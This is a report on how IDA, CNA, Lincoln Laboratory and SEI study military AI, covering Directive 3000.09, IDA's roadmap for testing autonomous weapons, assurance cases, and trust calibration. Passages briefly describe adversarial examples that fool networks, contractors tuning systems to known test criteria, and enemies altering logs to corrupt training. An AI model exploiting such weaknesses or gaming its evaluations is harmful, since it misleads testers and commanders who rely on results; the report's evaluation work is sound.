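# How the Pentagon's research centers study military AI: IDA, CNA, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute

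## What are defense FFRDCs, and who pays for their work on AI?

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization outside the US government that works for it under a long-term contract. A university, a nonprofit or sometimes a company runs the center, and a government agency, called the sponsor, approves and pays for the work. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025) sponsors ten FFRDCs. This report covers four that work on military AI: the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), CNA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Their staff devise tests for autonomous systems, build and secure AI software, study how people keep control over the use of force, and follow what Russia and China are doing.

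The FFRDC model dates from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and engineers for weapons work. Many people thought federal rules were too rigid to recruit and keep them, and many still do. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, explains that contractors operate the centers, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. Early examples were the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which the government set up to develop the atomic bomb. By February 2026, twelve agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 centers, and federal research spending at them came to more than $31 billion in fiscal 2024. According to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the Pentagon still keeps its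 own ten centers outside government on purpose, to get expertise that it cannot attract and retain in sufficient numbers itself.

### What the contract allows and forbids

The section *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, requires a center to meet a special long-term need that neither the agency's staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. In return, the center gets access that a normal contract would not give to sensitive government data, other suppliers' proprietary data, and government employees and facilities. This access matters a good deal for testing, because a drone maker will not willingly show its software to a rival but has less to fear from an evaluator that sells no drones.

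The access comes with restrictions. A center must operate in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, but it may work for other agencies when the private sector cannot supply the work. The ban on competing does not cover the parent organization, as Gallo notes, so Carnegie Mellon can bid for a federal research contract that SEI cannot.

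A project starts when a Pentagon office asks a center for a study or a prototype, according to *Defense Research Centers*, a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The project can go on contract only after the center's primary sponsor, the office responsible for the center as a whole, determines that the work suits an FFRDC and that only that center can meet the need. Congress also caps the total labor at all ten centers. For fiscal 2021, the cap was 6,053 staff-years (a staff-year is 1,810 paid hours of technical work), including 1,148 for centers that mainly write studies. According to the Department of Defense, requests far exceed the cap, so a new AI project generally has to displace other work.

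The Pentagon has historically awarded FFRDC contracts without competition. Before each renewal, and at least every five years, the primary sponsor must review whether anyone else could do the job. In the Navy's 2021 review of CNA, a hired vendor screened 1,645 possible alternatives down to 21. All 21 had the required skills in their own areas, but none had every competency, and the Navy kept CNA. This test is hard for an outsider to pass because it requires matching the incumbent's full range of skills. Some industry representatives have told Congress's auditors that other organizations could provide similar support.

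The centers have no products to sell, which helps them judge other organizations' products independently. But each center's sponsor approves every project and grades the center every year, mostly by surveying the offices that ordered the work. Those surveys measure whether the offices were satisfied rather than whether the advice changed anything, and the sponsors of six of the ten centers told GAO that they struggle to measure effectiveness.

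### Three kinds of center and four profiles

The Pentagon sorts its FFRDCs into three types by what they produce. Study and analysis centers, such as IDA's Systems and Analyses Center and CNA's Center for Naval Analyses, compare options and evaluate policies, strategies and systems to advise the Pentagon. Research and development laboratories, such as Lincoln Laboratory and SEI, build prototypes and new technology, although SEI also writes a lot of guidance. Systems engineering and integration centers help the Pentagon specify, assemble and test complex systems. The other defense FFRDCs are RAND's three study centers (Project Air Force, the Arroyo Center and the National Defense Research Institute), the systems engineering centers of the Aerospace Corporation and MITRE, and a second IDA center, which does cryptologic research for the National Security Agency.

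The four centers differ greatly in size. The figures below come from GAO and cover defense work in fiscal 2021.

| Center | Operator | Primary sponsor | Staff-years | Defense funding | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and Analyses Center | Institute for Defense Analyses | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | 498 | $174.7 million | 303 |
| Center for Naval Analyses | CNA Corporation | Assistant Secretary of the Navy for Research, Development and Acquisition | 255 | $95.6 million | 221 |
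| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | 1,134 | $726.5 million | 636 |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | 203 | $83.7 million | 195 |

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), in Alexandria, Virginia, is the closest of these centers to the Pentagon's testers. Its brochure *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* lists services including test concepts and metrics for autonomous systems, evaluations of how well people and AI perform as a team, benchmarks for generative models, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The brochure is promotional and promises to help the government "secure AI dominance", so it shows what IDA offers but not what it has delivered.

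CNA, in Arlington, Virginia, is the Navy's long-term source of analysis, though it also works for the Army, the Air Force and the Joint Staff. It traces its origins to 1942. Its work on AI has covered mistaken attacks, harm to civilians, and Russian and Chinese military programs. Its current contract is worth about $1.2 billion and can run through 2031.

Lincoln Laboratory, at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, had more staff-years than the other three combined and about twice their defense funding. Its traditional business is radar, sensors, communications and air defense. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Organization of Technical Groups* (2025) lists 56 numbered groups, and only one, AI Technology and Systems, has AI in its name. That count surely understates the work, since other groups, such as the one for autonomous systems engineering, almost certainly work on AI too. The laboratory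 also has its own supercomputing center.

SEI, in Pittsburgh, is the smallest of the four. It became known for a five-level scale that rates how well a contractor manages software development, and for its response to computer attacks after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* (2025) credits it with helping establish AI engineering as a discipline and launching a team that responds to security incidents in AI systems.

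In June 2025 the Air Force awarded Carnegie Mellon a five-year, $1.5 billion contract, without competition, to run SEI until June 2030, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* (2025). That averages $300 million a year. The previous contract was worth about $1.7 billion over ten years, or $170 million a year, yet SEI's defense funding in fiscal 2021 was about half that yearly average. Under the old contract, offices placed orders up to a stated limit. If the new one works the same way, the $1.5 billion is a ceiling and SEI may receive much less. The $1.5 billion also covers all of SEI's work, including software and cybersecurity projects that have little to do with AI.

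### The offices that order the work

Offices across the Pentagon request AI work, but three matter most for how the Pentagon tests AI. One is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The other two divide testing between them.

Developmental testing aims to find faults while engineers are still designing a system and can fix them cheaply. If a drone carries software that recognizes vehicles, for example, testers would want to know how often it confuses a truck with a tank, in what light and at what range, and why. The developmental test office belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering. IDA has supported it since 2009, when Congress directed the Pentagon to reestablish the post of director for this kind of testing. That support includes developing new test methods and drafting the guidance that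 the office issues, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Institute for Defense Analyses*.

In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions while someone plays an enemy trying to defeat it. Testers check whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system. The drone's software might recognize vehicles very well and still fail, for example because it raises so many alerts that the crew stops looking at them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this stage and approves the operational test plans for major weapons programs. That office is one of those that commission work from CNA.

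### What Directive 3000.09 requires of autonomous weapons

Much of the centers' work on testing and human control refers to one Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may track and rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the hit. An operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" does not count as a selection.

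The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of weapon be designed to let the people who command or operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate," and no rule requires a person to approve each shot. An official told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but this overstates the requirement. The directive clearly allows for weapons that choose their own targets after activation. For those weapons, the human judgment may lie in the decision to send the weapon to a certain place, for a certain time, against a certain kind of target.

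Developers must rigorously check such weapons' hardware and software and put the weapons through realistic developmental and operational testing. The evidence must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop the engagement or request operator input. Further testing may be necessary if the software or the surroundings change after the first operational tests.

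All this should mainly prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war and their orders permit. The directive defines "minimizing" failures as reducing their probability and consequences to acceptable levels, not to zero, while still accomplishing the mission. Someone therefore has to decide what is acceptable, and someone has to produce numbers to inform that decision. Neither task is straightforward for a machine-learned system, which is a large part of why the Pentagon turns to analysts.

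Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, provided that they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapons, so it can exclude an AI program that helps a headquarters staff plan an operation.

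These rules may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, as Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes it, "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee was also trying to put rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's June bill as stressing human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

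### What the public can see

The four centers carried out 1,355 defense projects in fiscal 2021. Sponsors largely decide what becomes public, and they classify or restrict many of the reports. GAO's auditors left classified contract documents out of their review. Outsiders cannot easily add up what the centers spend on AI. The Pentagon office that oversees the FFRDC program told the auditors that even it had met resistance when it asked for spending by project.

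The published reports are therefore not a random sample of the centers' work. An enemy would learn little from a general method for testing autonomous vehicles, but would learn how to beat a particular weapon from its test results. So the public record probably contains many frameworks and guidance documents but few findings about real systems. A center may also have studied a question even if no public report on it exists.

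## How does IDA propose to test a system whose behavior cannot be fully enumerated?

Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic testing, but no test range can stage every situation an autonomous system might face. IDA's fullest public answer is *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap for people who test military systems. Porter and colleagues want testers to find out how a system makes its decisions, check that explanation against what the system does, and then use it to predict behavior in untested situations. The roadmap describes methods at length but does not apply the whole scheme to a real weapon.

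IDA organizes its approach to testing around six challenges: generalizing from test results, measuring effectiveness, diagnosing the causes of decisions, testing realistically but safely, emergence (new behavior that appears when systems interact), and exploitation by an enemy.

### Which systems need different tests

Testers first have to know which systems need special treatment, and asking the people who run them does not work well. When the JAIC, then the Pentagon's AI office, asked acquisition programs whether they involved AI, it got no responses, though its own count was several hundred. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that budget or political worries may have kept some programs quiet, but experts also disagree about what counts as AI. A later GAO inventory, reprinted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), listed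 nearly 700 AI projects as of April 2021, excluding classified ones.

Porter and colleagues avoid the argument over labels by looking at decisions. For them, a system is autonomous in a task if it uses information about its surroundings to make at least one of three kinds of decision:

- Executive decisions set goals or constraints, such as "search the north ridge next" or "stay away from the village."
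- Perceptual decisions define the current situation, such as "that object is a truck."
- Procedural decisions choose the next action, such as a left turn.

The scheme adapts a 1972 theory by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem solving as a search through possible states of a problem. The scheme applies to one task at a time. A mine-clearing robot, for example, might choose its own path and identify the mines but let a person decide whether to disarm them.

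Even a landmine counts as autonomous under this definition, because its pressure plate "decides" whether a target is present. Testing a landmine requires no new methods, since testers understand what sets it off. A robot sentry that shoots at approaching enemies does much the same job, but testers may not know how it tells an enemy from a farmer. So how hard a system is to test depends less on how autonomous it is than on how well testers understand its choices.

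Porter and colleagues found Directive 3000.09, then in its 2012 version, of limited use to testers. The directive classifies weapons partly by how much a person supervises them. But testing should establish how much supervision a system needs, so testers can't take that as their starting point.

### Why more test runs are not enough

Suppose a drone's performance depends on ten conditions, such as light, range, weather and the kind of vehicle below. If each condition has five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per run, testing every combination once would take more than 18 years. Real conditions also vary continuously, and testers may not have identified all the ones that matter.

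Testers can sample the combinations instead, but ruling out rare failures takes many runs. Suppose the drone completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean runs. Either bound holds only for conditions like those sampled, so clean runs over desert are poor evidence of how the drone will perform over snow.

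Aircraft testers also face far more combinations than they can fly. They need relatively few flights because they understand aerodynamics well enough to test near the edges of an aircraft's safe range and infer that it is safe in between. What they know about one aircraft largely carries over to the next. Porter and colleagues point out that decision-making has no such shared physics, because two systems can reach the same answer from quite different information.

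IDA gives the example of a self-driving car trained where the ground usually rises at the edge of the road, as it does at a curb. The car may learn to look for the rise and seem to detect road edges perfectly well. On a cliff road there is no rise, so the car drives off the edge. The testers misunderstood what the car was responding to, even though its way of making decisions never changed. The usual margin of error doesn't cover that mistake, because it is valid only if the testers varied the conditions that matter.

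### Finding out how the system decides

The roadmap proposes that testers obtain, verify, validate and accredit (OVVA) a model of the system's decisions. The model describes which information changes the system's choices, and how. It can be incomplete, but it must predict the system's behavior well enough for the purpose.

How testers obtain the model depends on the system's design. If engineers wrote explicit rules, testers can read them. If the system is a single large neural network, testers have to vary its inputs systematically and map how its outputs change. For an image classifier, for instance, they can estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the label.

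Porter and colleagues prefer a hybrid design, a chain of modules that pass each other information a person can read. For example, one network might turn pixels into edges, another might turn edges into shapes, and a third might recognize an object from its shapes. Testers can feed known inputs to each module alone. They can then do the same with longer and longer parts of the chain, because a small error in an early module can grow in later ones.

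The next step is a quick check for obvious failures. If the model shows that a car finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines, an expert can see that the car will fail on gravel, and the designers can fix the problem before anyone pays for more tests.

Testers verify the model by using it to predict what the system will do in new situations and looking for wrong predictions, mostly in simulation. They validate it by repeating this under increasingly realistic conditions, including live trials, which also show whether the simulation was accurate. They revise the model after each wrong prediction. Unexpectedly good behavior counts against the model as much as bad behavior does, because either shows that the testers have misunderstood something. A weakness the model correctly predicts does not count against it, since commanders can plan around a weakness they know about. Finally,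 the responsible authority accredits the model, accepting it for a stated use.

All this requires the manufacturer's cooperation. The programs that Porter and colleagues had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let them instrument the systems. An FFRDC sells no competing product, but that was evidently not enough to secure cooperation. The roadmap therefore urges the Pentagon to obtain rights to the decision software and its data, though it concedes that developers will fight this.

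#### Does a deep network have a decision model?

Testers need a model of a neural network's behavior that is simple enough to reason with. The network's own parameters determine every output, but they are far too complex for this purpose, and there may be no simple model that is also accurate. In 2020, Porter and colleagues described attempts to link parts of a network to recognizable features as extremely labor-intensive, with mixed results.

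They also identified a circular problem in testing opaque networks. Testers want a simulation to learn which features of the world affect the system's decisions, but they can trust the simulation only if it reproduces those features. Live trials could reveal them, but such trials are expensive, and someone must first decide that the system is safe enough to try.

Testers trust an approximate model because it has made correct predictions in the situations they tried, but in other situations it may be wrong without warning, just like the network it describes. Testers therefore still face the coverage problem, though in a milder form, since even a rough model helps them choose the most informative runs. OVVA looks strongest for modular systems. For one large network, it is a good way to find faults but provides only weak evidence that the network will behave well in untested conditions.

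Methods for testing even modular systems are incomplete. Porter and colleagues reported that IDA's statisticians had a method for estimating how errors build up across separately tested modules. Yet in a 2024 abstract in IDA's Test Science Research Document Library, Dhruv Patel and two colleagues still described the validation of linked models, where one model's output is the next one's input, as "poorly understood." The abstract concerns simulations rather than the parts of an AI system, but the statistical problem is much the same.

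### Measuring decisions and finding their causes

Measuring effectiveness means judging whether the system's decisions were appropriate, and the three kinds of decision need different measures. Procedural decisions are the easiest to judge, because testers can usually see whether the system achieved its goal. If an autopilot is supposed to hold a certain altitude, they can check the altitude.

Executive decisions are harder to judge from results, since a mission can fail even when the goal was sensible. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress along the way, much as yards gained in American football are a better measure of a single play than the final score. They knew of no organized Pentagon effort to develop such measures for combat. They also suggest borrowing from military training, where instructors ask students to explain a questionable decision and then judge the reasoning.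 This would work only if the AI system's explanation accurately reflected how it made the decision.

To test perceptual decisions, testers need an accurate record of whether the object was really there, and they need to know how common such objects are in the field. Porter and colleagues imagine a system that checks routes for mines. In a test with 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones, it flags 99 of the mined routes and passes 95 of the clear ones, so it is right 97 percent of the time. But outside the test, far fewer than half of all routes have mines. If one in ten does, a warning is correct only 69 percent of the time. If one in a hundred does, the figure falls to 17 percent.

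The roadmap calls these percentages the system's accuracy, but strictly they are the chance that a mine is present when the system reports one. Missing a mine is more dangerous than a false alarm. If one route in ten is mined, about one in 860 of the routes the system passes as clear would still have a mine. A commander needs both numbers and can't calculate either from the 97 percent alone.

A contractor who knows exactly how testers will score a system can tune it to score well. Porter and colleagues would therefore use several overlapping measures, keep the exact criteria from the contractors, and test the system in places the developers could not use for training. Contractors may well object to hidden criteria, and the roadmap does not explain how to write them into a contract.

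It also advises the Pentagon not to pursue systems that keep learning during operations, at least for now, because each change might invalidate earlier test results. Instead, systems would save their new experiences, and developers would periodically retrain and retest the systems.

#### Recording decisions from the inside

Diagnosing the cause of a decision requires data that a human observer cannot collect. An observer might write "dusk, light rain" for two runs in which the system's sensors received quite different data. Porter and colleagues therefore propose a built-in infrastructure for recording data, which logs what the sensors received, what the system concluded at each stage, and what it did. A secure pipeline then carries the logs to a central store, where testers and developers can use them.

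If a drone reports a truck as a tank, for example, analysts can check whether the camera failed, the classifier made a mistake, or a later module mishandled a correct label. They can also change one part of the recorded input and rerun the system to see if the error persists. Early in testing they may have to record nearly everything, but later they can record only what has proved useful.

Again, modular systems benefit most. In a single large network, it is unclear what to record between the input and the output, so the log may record an error but not its cause. The recordings are also a security risk. An enemy who gained access to them might partly reconstruct the system or, by altering them, corrupt its later training.

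### Letting a system earn riskier tasks

Some systems are too dangerous to test live but operate in conditions too complicated to simulate well. Porter and colleagues compare them to a robot neurosurgeon. No simulated brain would be good enough to certify it, and nobody would test it on real patients. Hospitals face the same problem with new doctors, so they let residents do low-risk work under supervision, ask them what they would do in harder cases, and give them more freedom as they prove competent.

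The roadmap applies this to weapons and calls it "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding." In its example, an autonomous fighter aircraft is first approved only for reconnaissance. During these missions, it also records what it would have done with its electronic attack functions. If those decisions look sound, it may begin attacking equipment electronically, with a person approving each attack.

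A hypothetical drone that must search for tanks before it may fire at them shows how the methods fit together.

1. Testers split the mission into decisions. The drone chooses where to search (executive), identifies vehicles (perceptual) and plots its flight path (procedural).
2. They obtain a decision model and learn that the drone relies heavily on engine heat. The model predicts that it will miss a tank that has stood cold overnight, and a trial confirms this. The developers retrain the drone, and the testers start again.
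3. The drone passes an operational test for searching, and a unit receives it with its weapons disabled.
4. On every search, the drone records which vehicles it would have struck. Analysts compare these "shadow" decisions with the best available record of what was there. In an exercise that record can be excellent, because the vehicles can carry trackers. In combat it may be poor.
5. If the shadow decisions hold up, the unit enables the weapons, but a person must approve each strike. The commander would need still more evidence before dropping that requirement.

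Under Directive 3000.09, dropping it would probably turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development. Graded fielding assumes that the manufacturer has already built the riskier functions, so the officials would have to make their first decision before any of this field evidence existed.

Porter and colleagues also cite Air Force software that can make live tests safer by taking control if an aircraft enters conditions that the testers have forbidden. When testers lack enemy equipment, the researchers suggest using friendly equipment in its place. A human pilot can pretend that a friendly F-35 is a Chinese fighter, and testers can make a modular system treat it as one by changing the label that its perceptual module passes on. In one large network, testers have no obvious place to make that change.

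#### Would supervised fielding reveal rare failures?

Shadow testing would often miss rare mistakes. If the drone would mistake a bus for a tank in one of every 10,000 strike decisions, a thousand shadow decisions would have slightly less than a 10 percent chance of including one such mistake.

Drones have an advantage over medical residents, since every copy can run the same software and analysts can pool the results. A hundred drones that each made ten shadow decisions a day would produce 30,000 in a month. If none were wrong, the error rate would be below about one in 10,000, by the same arithmetic as before. But the decisions would not be independent, because most would come from the same places and season. People would also have to check a huge number of them, and a software update could invalidate some of the old evidence.

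Shadow decisions are also limited because they don't change the drone's surroundings. A real strike would raise smoke and scatter the other vehicles, and the drone would then have to choose again under those new conditions. A log of imaginary strikes contains none of these later choices. Porter and colleagues raise a similar objection to testing with recorded footage, because the drone can't move to get a better view of an ambiguous object.

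The comparison with doctors also has a weakness, which follows from a point in the roadmap itself. Porter and colleagues note that a driving test for a sixteen-year-old can be short because examiners already assume a great deal about human eyesight, motor control and the wish to stay alive. They warn that testers can't assume any of this about a machine. Examiners make similar assumptions about medical residents. A hundred good decisions by a neural network are therefore weaker evidence than a hundred good operations by a surgeon, partly because we know how human skill carries over from one patient to the next.

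Graded fielding still seems much better than releasing every function at once. It limits the harm a system can do while evidence comes in, and it should catch common errors. But it depends on supervisors staying alert for rare events, which people do badly. Porter and colleagues advise extreme skepticism when a program offers human oversight as a late fix for a faulty system.

### Testing with other systems and against an enemy

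Two systems that work well separately may behave in unexpected ways together, because each can put the other in a situation its developers never tested. Human operators usually work around such problems, but fewer operators will be present as autonomy spreads. Even a system that has worked for years may start to misbehave when a new one is added.

Testing every combination of systems is impossible, so in their roadmap Porter and colleagues propose narrowing the choice in stages. Analysts first map which systems are likely to affect each other, how much the interaction matters to the mission, and whether a person stands between them. They then run many simplified simulations, examine the odd results in more detailed ones, and use a regular joint exercise to check whether the simulations match reality. Porter and colleagues favor a central organization for this work because otherwise the Army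 and the Air Force might each pay to test the same pair of systems. The exercise would be better at revealing strange behavior than at explaining it, because many things change at once.

The calculation with 300 clean runs assumes that the drone will meet conditions at random, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which it fails. Researchers have altered a picture of a panda so that a network labeled it a gibbon, and have 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a gun. Developers can patch a particular weakness, but changing the network may damage its other abilities, and some other input will probably still fool it.

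Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to compare how quickly an enemy could find a way to exploit the system with how quickly its developers could respond. They also propose separate software that watches for attacks while the system runs. Their best example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. In 2018, professional players worked out how to beat it within a single game. A retrained version defeated the world champions 2–0 the next year, but after OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days, some players learned to beat it consistently. Testers who had seen only the match against the champions would have overrated the program.

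Measuring speed is sensible, but the results may mislead. If a friendly team finds an exploit in six weeks, the job takes six weeks at most, and a better-funded enemy may need only one week.

### From test results to permission to use the system

Someone still has to decide whether all this evidence is sufficient. David Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), also from IDA, addresses that decision. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when used correctly, dependably avoids undesirable behavior, and is dependably used correctly by the people who will work with it.

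The requirement about users is easy to overlook. A self-driving car may drive well for hours and then need its bored passenger to take over at once. Tate argues that such a car can't be trustworthy, however good its software is. He also cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in ordinary practice without improving detection.

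Tate objects to the common advice to "build trust in" because designers can make a system more trustworthy, but other people decide whether to trust it. Those people need different evidence. An operator has to know when to rely on the system, while a regulator wants to know whether it meets the rules. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicized that the captain's wife was on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but was of no use to a regulator.

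For official decisions, Tate recommends an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. In Tate's account, the purpose of testing is to produce evidence for these arguments. Engineers already use assurance cases for safety and cybersecurity. For the search drone, one claim might be that it will report civilian trucks as tanks less than 1 percent of the time in a certain valley by day. The evidence could include clean test runs, a validated decision model and logs from earlier searches. The case would also need an argument that the test conditions resembled the valley, and a skeptical reviewer should probably check that argument first.

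The National Academies quoted that account in 2023 and then asked how much testing is enough. They answered that it depends on the urgency, the risks and the system, and that operators have as much say in it as developers and testers. This answer is reasonable, but it does not set a numerical target for test directors.

Assurance cases can't make up for missing evidence, but they make the gaps easier to see. Tate wrote that, for the foreseeable future, the choice was between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and limiting what they may do. He also concluded that assured, trustworthy systems are "not beyond our abilities," and pointed to existing methods and software tools. That seems right for modular systems with narrow tasks, but the difficulties that Porter and colleagues describe justify less confidence about large opaque networks.

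### What IDA does with language models

Language models make the coverage problem much worse. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens, and real prompts are often far longer. Most are nonsense, but no one can list the sensible ones either. Many language models also consist of one large network, and OVVA works least well on that design.

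The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) offers red teaming and benchmarks tailored to particular uses of generative AI. It also offers statistical analysis of where models fail and interpretability analysis, which tries to explain a model's outputs from what happens inside it. These services match the issues in the roadmap fairly closely. For example, interpretability analysis could help testers obtain a decision model, and red teamers look for ways to exploit one. IDA's brochure does not explain the methods.

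Tailored benchmarks fill a gap. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. A high score on a general benchmark does little to show a headquarters whether a model will summarize its intelligence reports correctly.

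IDA's own researchers have pointed out that a benchmark alone can't settle that question. In a 2023 briefing listed in the Test Science Research Document Library, Brian Vickers and colleagues, including Porter, warned that tests of AI often focus on the algorithm's accuracy and neglect the whole system's performance, and that traditional operational tests can miss new sources of risk. A year later, Adam Miller and colleagues proposed testing AI by combining data from many sources, but they illustrated the method with an invented test and wrote that "large questions remain" about testing AI in operational settings.

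IDA also uses language models in its own work. Arun Maiya's *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025) shows how analysts can use them to summarize defense legislation by topic, sort answers to open-ended surveys, find which parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation rest on statutes, and search research grants for new trends. Maiya works with an open-source toolkit that can run models on an organization's own computers, so sensitive files don't have to be sent elsewhere. The paper does not propose a way to test military AI.

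Maiya writes that a model can sort survey answers in minutes instead of weeks. The paper reports no error rates for this or the other uses, so readers cannot tell how much less accurate the faster method might be. Maiya warns that models invent facts and that analysts may rely too much on the models. Maiya recommends checking outputs against inputs automatically and having experts review the passages a model cites.

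## Can people tell when to rely on an AI system?

Tests can reveal the conditions in which a system makes mistakes, but this helps only if its operators know when to doubt it. Porter and colleagues therefore want the Pentagon to assess whether troops will have "appropriately calibrated trust" in their systems. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies. They act on its mistakes if they rely on it too much, and they lose the benefit of a system that works if they rely on it too little, which researchers call disuse.

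Suppose a drone's detector raises 100 alerts for enemy vehicles, and 80 of them are correct. An operator who accepts every alert acts on 20 false alarms, some of which may be civilian trucks, while one who ignores them all misses 80 enemy vehicles.

An operator needs to know which alerts to doubt, as well as how many. Suppose 80 of 100 alerts are real. An operator who accepts 80 at random will accept about 64 real alerts and reject about four false ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 that come from accepting every alert. Now suppose 57 of the 60 daytime alerts are real, but only 23 of the 40 at dusk. An operator who accepts the daytime alerts and checks the dusk alerts with a second sensor, which is right nine times in ten, makes about seven mistakes, compared with 20 from accepting every alert.

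In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) at Lincoln Laboratory distinguish trust calibration from trust resolution. Calibration is the match between people's trust in a system and its capability, while resolution is the match between the situations in which people trust the system and those in which it works. For example, an operator who checks alerts only at dusk has good trust resolution if dusk is when the system is unreliable. Most work on measuring trust so far concerns its overall level, which is easier to ask about.

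### IDA's nine questions

Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is behavior. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, point out that people may use a system they don't think is any good because a job is boring or too strenuous to do alone. Testers who only watch people use a system can misjudge those people's trust in it, so IDA wrote a questionnaire to measure trust.

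Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, in 2020. It has nine statements, and scores range from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more trust. Four statements concern the operator's understanding of what the system should do, what it can do, what its limits are, and how it carries out tasks. The other five concern the system's performance. They cover whether it helps the operator achieve goals, behaves consistently, performs as it should, provides information the operator is comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises the operator.

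Wojton and colleagues tried the questionnaire on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both, the answers fell into two statistical clusters that matched understanding and performance. Scores on these clusters also predicted scores on theoretically related measures. This is decent evidence that TOAST measures a coherent attitude. But people who say they understand a system's limits may be wrong, and a high score is good only if the system is reliable. A 6 out of 7 would be reasonable for a detector that is right 95 percent of the time but worrying for one that is right 60 percent. Testers who want to know whether trust is well calibrated also have to measure the system's reliability.

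Porter and Fealing then examined whether TOAST scores were related to people's behavior. They recruited 294 people online to sort full bullet cartridges from empty casings using a simulated AI system called Helper. Helper was right 90 percent of the time for half of the participants and 60 percent of the time for the other half. In the first phase, participants could accept each of Helper's decisions or take over and sort the object themselves. In the second, they made this choice for four objects at a time, and the penalty for a mistake varied from 1 to 100 points. They completed TOAST before training and after each phase.

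After the first phase, trust had fallen among people with the poor Helper and had not changed significantly among those with the good one, roughly as it should if trust is well calibrated. But after the second phase, it had fallen by a similar amount in both groups, although neither Helper had become less accurate. Reliance was surprisingly stable. On average, participants settled into a steady pattern by about the fifteenth of 49 decisions, and 43 percent kept the same pattern throughout. The share who chose to sort by hand rose only from 56 percent to between 60 and 69 percent as the penalties grew.

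Final TOAST scores had essentially no correlation with the measure of participants' reliance (r = −0.03). That measure was the slope of a curve showing how much a person's choices changed as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, so the test could have missed a real link between trust and the overall amount of reliance. The task was also artificial, and 120 of the 419 people who started it quit early. Porter and Fealing conclude that widespread use of TOAST would help researchers predict how users will accept new systems, but their experiment doesn't support this.

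TOAST is probably still better than what many testers use. IDA's Adam Miller noted in a 2024 presentation, listed in the Test Science Research Document Library, that unvalidated surveys remain common in military testing.

### SEI's center and the Army's soldiers

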